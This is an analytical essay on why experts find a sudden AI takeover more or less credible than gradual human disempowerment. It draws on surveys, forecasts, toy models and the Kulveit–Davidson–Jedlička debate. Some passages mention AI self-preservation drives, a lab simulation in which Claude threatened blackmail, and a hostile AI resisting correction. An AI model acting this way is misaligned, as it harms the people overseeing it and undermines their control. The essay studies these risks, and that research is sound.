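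The answers formed two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a controllable tool: future systems won't have goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and others exaggerate the catastrophic risks. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent: advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are correlations between beliefs, so an individual could hold some from each cluster.

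Someone who thinks of AI as a tool could doubt a takeover and still believe in gradual disempowerment, but Field didn't ask how many respondents held both views.

The averages suggest that academics and safety researchers disagreed less about an AI villain's motive than about whether people could stop it. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 3.35 on whether drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge, and safety researchers averaged 3.71. On whether people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29. Many academics seem to accept that a machine could have hostile aims but doubt that it could act on them. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so this comparison is tentative.

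Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, because people who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think others exaggerated the risks. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

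Field also tested whether a vivid story changed experts' minds. Respondents read one of four texts, including a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and, as a baseline, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of the texts clearly changed opinions more than the others. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text if evenly divided, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. One respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that the storytelling made at least one expert trust a text less.

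Asked in another question for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one expert named the idea that the risk comes from "rogue AI" rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate". The expert's examples of such harms were fake news that destroys a common view of the world, automation that increases inequality, and autonomous weapons that lead to more military confrontation. This expert evidently found the slow account more credible and thought most people found it less credible.

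Other respondents rejected the idea of a villainous AI without proposing a slow process instead. One was more worried about "evil corporations" than evil AI. Another named as a misconception the idea that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in "many movies". But some thought the mistake was to rule out catastrophe, or to assume that people could turn the systems off. Field published only a selection of the answers, and the question invited people to attack a view they disliked, so the comments are evidence that these opinions exist but not of how common they are.

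### Thousands of researchers, few comparisons

AI Impacts runs much larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. For each of 11 bad scenarios for the next 30 years, at least a third of the researchers thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to AI Impacts. The scenarios quoted in TIME's article *Katja Grace* include authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people and AI worsening economic inequality, which needs no villain.

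AI researchers therefore don't worry only about robots. But experts' concern may be a poor guide to what they believe. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short scenarios about what AI might do. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely but less risky than the public did.

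The AI Impacts surveys also include a question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which combines the two dangers. In 2023 the median answer was 5%. The latest edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, covers a 2024 survey. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18% for this question, from 1,489 answers. About a tenth of the people contacted took part. The median has doubled, but we can't tell whether researchers became more worried about a takeover, a slow decline or both.

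A more recent news report has the same limitation. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could favour that because of either danger.

Even if a survey asked about the dangers separately, the answers would depend heavily on the wording. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but didn't give the same chance to every occupation being fully automated until 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so it's hard to see why automating them all should take 69 years longer. A researcher might likewise give different answers about "AI takeover" and "humans no longer making the important decisions".

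### Forecasters

Forecasters should be harder to fool with a good story, because they practise starting from how often similar things have happened. But a good story can still fool them, as it did the forecasters in Istanbul. They also have no past AI catastrophes to count, and no way to learn from their mistakes about human extinction.

The best-known forecasts don't separate sudden catastrophes from slow ones. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was roughly 3% among AI specialists, which is the figure Saeri and colleagues cite, and about 0.4% among superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. Both numbers leave out most cases of gradual disempowerment, in which people may lose control of their future but survive.

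A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), comes a little closer to answering this question. It brought together a small group of sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and a group more worried about AI. The two groups disagreed enormously about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, but much less about the chance of a very bad outcome over the next thousand years. Perhaps the sceptics found a slow loss of control easier to believe than a fast one. But a longer period also leaves more time for a sudden takeover, so their long-term forecasts don't show that they expected a slower process.

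Forecasting may also favour sudden events because someone has to judge whether each prediction came true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey that asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. Experts disagreed widely, but a judge could settle the question by checking for an accepted proof. There is no such test for whether humans will have lost control of their institutions by 2040. Organisers may therefore ask about takeovers and extinction more often, whatever forecasters believe.

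Individual experts' published estimates can hide the same distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. Christiano's listed figure is 46%, which in his 2023 post *My views on "doom"* was the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, slightly less than half of that total. The rest covered other disasters, such as war or a permanent dystopia.

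### Why experts may write more about takeover

Experts seem to write about takeover more than their stated beliefs justify. Clarke and colleagues noted that the "Superintelligence" scenario had received far more scrutiny than others their respondents considered about as likely. Kasirzadeh argues that the literature often neglects accumulative catastrophes. Clarke and colleagues' observation is the stronger evidence because they compared attention with probability estimates from the same field, though nobody counted the papers.

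The reasons for the imbalance are conjecture, but one may be that takeover is easier to study in a laboratory. A researcher can repeatedly run a simulation like the one in which Claude threatened blackmail, and count how often the model makes the threat. Other researchers can repeat the test on later models. Nobody can rerun an economy a hundred times to see how often voters lose their influence. A researcher who thought the two dangers equally likely might still spend a career on takeover, because experiments on it yield publishable results.

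Experts' jobs may have a similar effect. AI companies employ people to make their models safer, and those people can try to fix a model that resists its operators, but a company can't fix the political effects of mass unemployment by retraining its model. Takeover also had a head start, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, whereas in 2021 most of the alternatives were only a few years old and existed mainly as blog posts.

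Experts may also talk about takeover because they think it is more urgent. Someone who expects a takeover in five years and a slow decline in thirty has good reason to discuss the takeover first. In September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

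A slower story appeared the same week in the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, described people delegating more and more decisions to AI and so giving it increasing power. This appeared in the article as an explanation of how AI might become dangerous enough to destroy humanity, so a reader could easily take the slow process for the start of a takeover story.

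The surveys give no good reason to think experts as a whole find sudden takeover easier to believe. Risk specialists surveyed in 2020 thought it no more likely than a slow loss of control, and some other AI researchers rejected it precisely because it had a machine villain. But experts have written more about sudden takeover, and that imbalance can matter even if it began for practical reasons. People have spent thousands of hours finding and repairing weak points in the argument for takeover, and far fewer on the argument for a slow loss of control.

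## Is the slow account doubted because of bias or because its argument has gaps?

Someone may doubt gradual disempowerment because it has no villain, or because they have found a step in the argument that doesn't follow. To tell which, we need to look at the argument.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why modern societies have served human interests as well as they have. Economies, cultures and states have needed human work and thought, so the people in charge have had to keep everyone else reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI does the same work better and more cheaply, this reason disappears, even if nobody wants to harm anyone.

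Companies that replace their staff with AI can undercut those that don't. People lose their wages and, as consumers, much of their influence over what companies make. Managers also hand decisions to AI, because waiting for a human slows the company down.

Culture has always depended on people to create it and pass it on. A way of life that left its followers unable to feed themselves or raise children tended to die out with them. If AI systems produce most songs, news and arguments, and keep many people company, ideas that harm people could spread without this limit.

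States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that could fund itself by taxing AI profits, and use AI for administration and policing, would need its citizens' cooperation less.

Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. A government could try to protect jobs by law, but the companies that gain from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Decision-makers who resisted would fall behind those who didn't. The loss could become permanent and might end in extinction, because people need a lot of land, energy and food that an AI-run economy could use for something else.

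### A government that no longer needs its taxpayers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the argument about the state works. Suppose a government collects 100 units of tax a year, 80 from wages and 20 from AI profits. Its citizens want new hospitals, which would cost 10 units. If the government refuses, half the workers will strike, emigrate or stop declaring their income. The AI companies want weaker rules on automation, and half of them will move abroad if they don't get them.

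| | Start | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tax from wages** | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| **Tax from AI profits** | 20 | 70 | 140 |
| **Total revenue** | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| **Loss if half of the workers stop paying** | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| **Loss if half of the AI companies leave** | 10 | 35 | 70 |

At the start, refusing to build the hospitals would cost the government 40 units and building them costs 10, so it builds them. In the middle period it still builds them, but it now has more reason to fear the companies than the workers. By the late period, refusing costs only 5 units, so the government saves money by refusing, although it is richer than ever. Refusing becomes the less expensive choice once wage taxes fall below 20 units, even if nobody in the government dislikes its citizens.

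But the calculation leaves out elections. Suppose that ministers would give up 8 units to avoid angering voters. In the late period, they would then lose 5 + 8 = 13 units by refusing the hospitals, which is more than 10, so the citizens would still get them. The government would stop listening only if the value of a contented electorate also fell below 5 units. This could happen if AI made it cheaper to change voters' minds than to build hospitals, or if automated police made unrest less of a threat. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes of this kind, but each prediction needs its own evidence.

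Oil-rich countries offer a partial test, because their governments also depend on income that takes few workers to produce. Michael Ross (2001) found that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general sign that oil had made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Representation can therefore survive when the state depends less on workers' taxes, at least where institutions are already strong. However, even an oil state needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a state that had automated them would lack that restraint.

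### Would anyone still be in charge?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence in this way. He doubts that everyone would, because people will own the companies and AI systems and receive the profits even if wages disappear. The owners can have AI invest their money, and governments can tax what AI systems earn. Davidson therefore expects power to be concentrated in a small group of humans. If researchers solve technical alignment, he guesses that all humans losing power is ten times less likely than such a concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

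He could accept every number in the table and still make this objection, because the ministers and the companies' owners remain in the late period.

Kulveit replied that owning something on paper doesn't guarantee control of it. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, and people without wages would have nothing to fall back on if the state stopped doing so. His example was the British tax authority, whose name, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, suggests that the king controls it. Medieval kings could strongly influence what their officials collected and could spend the proceeds, but today's king can do neither.

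Another commenter pointed out that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a war with Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. This history supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power behind it. It gives less support to the idea that power can be lost without a fight, which is the part of the slow account that most needs a precedent.

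If Davidson is right, most people would still lose their influence, but the story would be closer to having a villain. Owners who knew everyone else was becoming powerless and could stop it, but preferred the profits, would resemble Knobe's chairman.

### Why wouldn't people stop it?

Davidson also asks why leaders would let themselves lose control. A few governments and companies dominate AI, so few people would need to agree. Truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders of the danger, and the leaders would have every reason to listen. They could also set millions of AI systems to work on any remaining flaws in alignment, which makes it harder to believe that AI would stay slightly misaligned for decades.

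Noticing a problem isn't always enough to solve it. The farmers on Alexander's polluted lake all know why the water is dirty. But an agreement among 1,000 farmers is much harder to keep than one among a dozen leaders who deal with one another repeatedly, because each leader can retaliate against anyone who breaks it.

Kulveit's co-authors gave several reasons to expect failure anyway. Leaders who would all gain from a deal might still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Some might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI take over afterwards, and each leader who did so would put pressure on the rest. Leaders already appoint bad advisers when better ones are available, so they may not want truthful advice from a machine.

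In his own answer, Kulveit said he expects a government's AI to be loyal to the government as an institution, and he thinks the people at the top of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they direct it. Davidson wasn't persuaded, and asked why those people wouldn't foresee this and change the AI's goals, or why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't protect the state's citizens, as states are supposed to do.

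Davidson had already tried to write the most convincing version of the slow account in his essay. In that version, hundreds of companies sell AI products, and customers prefer the ones that flatter them. Developers stop offering truthful advice on awkward subjects because it makes them look bad. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as that AI systems deserve to inherit the future. Governments can't make a binding agreement because each would have to inspect the code and training data behind the other's AI, and neither will allow it. Davidson found this "more convincing than I expected", but he still thought it unlikely that culture would change so drastically. He also noted that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that this honesty might carry over to subjects where they can't.

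Supporters of the slow account can be much more confident. The commentary *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai* treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome, even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users. Readers of the same arguments therefore disagree about how strong competition will be relative to people's wish to stay in control.

### Where are the people who fight back?

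Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people are too passive in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and in Kasirzadeh's story of accumulating harms. He finds only positive feedback in them, which makes the danger grow, and no negative feedback, which would hold it back.

One of Jedlička's objections is that the slow account leaves out how people act on what they believe is happening. If customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, people who expect AI to make them powerless may act long before it does. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to change how AI develops. A widely believed forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent it.

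Jedlička also expects organised opposition. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, and he thinks this may make them better at organising. He also doubts that the same decline would happen everywhere, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government has more control over companies.

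These are good reasons to expect more turmoil than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but weaker reasons to expect a different outcome. The Luddites resisted new machines, but the British government sent troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution, which they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain, though he thinks they say too little about it.

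Jedlička makes other concessions. He warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of judging the odds only from cases that turned out well, because societies that escaped earlier dangers may not escape this one. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. Lock-in, one of the social processes he wants to include, would also support the slow account. After Britain chose a standard railway gauge in 1846, every new mile of track made the choice harder to reverse, and dependence on AI could become harder to reverse in the same way.

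The disagreement is largely about whether people can still resist as they lose influence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people start with 100 points of influence and competition takes away 4 points a year. If they also win back a tenth of the missing points each year, their influence settles at 60, where the yearly gain (0.1 × 40) equals the yearly loss.

Now suppose that winning influence back requires influence, because people need money, votes and allies to do it. The yearly gain might then be

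0.1 × (influence ÷ 100) × (100 − influence).

The yearly gain in influence is at most 2.5 points, when influence is at 50. Competition takes 4 points a year, so influence falls to zero. If competition took only 2 points a year, influence would settle at about 72. But if a war or an economic crash pushed it below about 28, it would keep falling and never recover.

Jedlička objects that the scenarios leave out the yearly gain. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the gain shrinks when people need it most. No one has measured either the gain or the loss, so a reader can reasonably doubt the slow account without a preference for villains.

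### What can a sceptic fairly ask for?

A sceptic can fairly ask what would count as disempowerment. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This rules out a lot of ordinary delegation. A company's board hands most decisions to a chief executive, but can change her instructions or dismiss her. An assessment would also have to specify whose influence matters and which decisions people can still challenge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes the danger seriously but still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines it, partly because small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had given up their authority.

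A sceptic can also ask how each step leads to the next. In Chin's pathway, widespread AI leads to lost jobs and then to lost autonomy, and Davidson and Jedlička mainly dispute the last step. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to explain that step. In its account, AI systems allocate a government's resources to whatever is most noticeable, and human deliberation starts to look like a harmful delay. Each time the systems bypass officials, the officials lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge them. They end up with formal authority but little real power, although nobody meant them harm.

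Researchers could test parts of the slow account by counting how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations and checking whether those officials can still do the work without it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests an earlier stage to look for, in which workers lose out to teams of humans and AI systems before they have to compete with AI alone. If such teams continued to outperform AI alone, companies would have a lasting reason to employ people, and the slow account would be hard to defend. It would also be hard to defend if countries that limited automation kept up with those that didn't, or if governments went on serving their citizens after wage taxes had collapsed.

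The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their scepticism on mechanisms. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can benefit. They expect many jobs to consist of supervising AI, since companies that can't control their systems will have accidents and lose customers. Anyone who thinks people will lose control therefore needs to explain why companies would give up this supervision.

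Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of stories about rogue AI and take slower harms such as inequality and concentrated power more seriously, so they don't doubt the slow account because it lacks a villain. Part of their challenge can be answered, because an insurance company could supervise its AI perfectly and still employ no claims clerks, and the loss of wages is what weakens citizens in the tax example. Their timetable, which would give governments decades to respond, is harder to answer.

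Some demands are unfair because only a story with a culprit could meet them, such as the demand to know who would want the catastrophe or on which day humanity would lose control. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer by rising into the upper atmosphere, breaking apart in sunlight and releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. They named no culprit and no decisive day, but other scientists could test each step. It would have been absurd to reject their theory because refrigerator makers didn't intend to harm the ozone layer.

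Sceptics can also cite the same history, because people noticed the damage and governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals responsible. But thinning ozone did not weaken the governments that had to act. In gradual disempowerment, the harm falls on the people and institutions that would have to correct it, and supporters of the argument need to establish this claim above all.

There is a reason to find the slow account more convincing when the AI systems are misaligned, as Davidson does, though this might look like a preference for villains. A hostile AI would notice attempts to correct the problem and work against them, which an impersonal process doesn't obviously do. Without a villain, competition has to be strong enough to defeat those attempts, so Davidson is right to ask how strong it would be, and to ask for concrete examples of profitable activities that would harm people.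 His demand would be unfair if he had been told exactly how competition would overcome each attempt and still wanted to know who was behind it.

### Explaining a belief doesn't refute it

Even if psychologists showed that people doubt the slow account because it has no villain, the account could still be false. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a belief true or false by where it came from. C. S. Lewis mocked a common version, in which people explain why an opponent holds a mistaken view before showing that it is mistaken. In his example, a man argues that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his wife replies that he only says so because he is a man.

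Anyone in the debate about AI can attribute an opponent's view to bias. A sceptic can say that people believe in takeover because they have seen *The Terminator*, or, like the journalist in Quanta, that people fear machines that seem to want things. A believer can answer that sceptics dismiss takeover because it reminds them of the same film. Supporters of the slow account can say that others reject it because it lacks a villain, and those others can reply that it appeals to people who already distrust large companies. Jedlička adds that financial interests distort the whole debate. These explanations could all be partly true, but they can't show which catastrophe is more likely, because takeover and gradual disempowerment could both happen, or neither might.

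The cause of a belief affects how much weight other people should give it. Suppose that 80 out of 100 readers would doubt the slow account if it were false. If 80 would also doubt it if it were true, because they can't picture a disaster without a culprit, their doubt isn't evidence either way. If only 60 would doubt a true account, their doubt is weak evidence that the account is false. Someone who was undecided and learned that a randomly chosen reader doubted the account should become about 57% confident that it was false (80 ÷ 140). The more biased the readers are in this way, the closer this figure gets to 50%, but their bias doesn't turn their doubt into evidence that the account is true.

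The published objections depend much less on the readers' psychology, because anyone can check them. Davidson's question about who would own the AI systems and Jedlička's question about resistance would be good ones even if films about killer robots had biased both men. People sometimes invent reasons for doubts they already had, so bias may have led some critics to look for gaps. But the gaps they found are real, and supporters of the slow account would still have to fill them.
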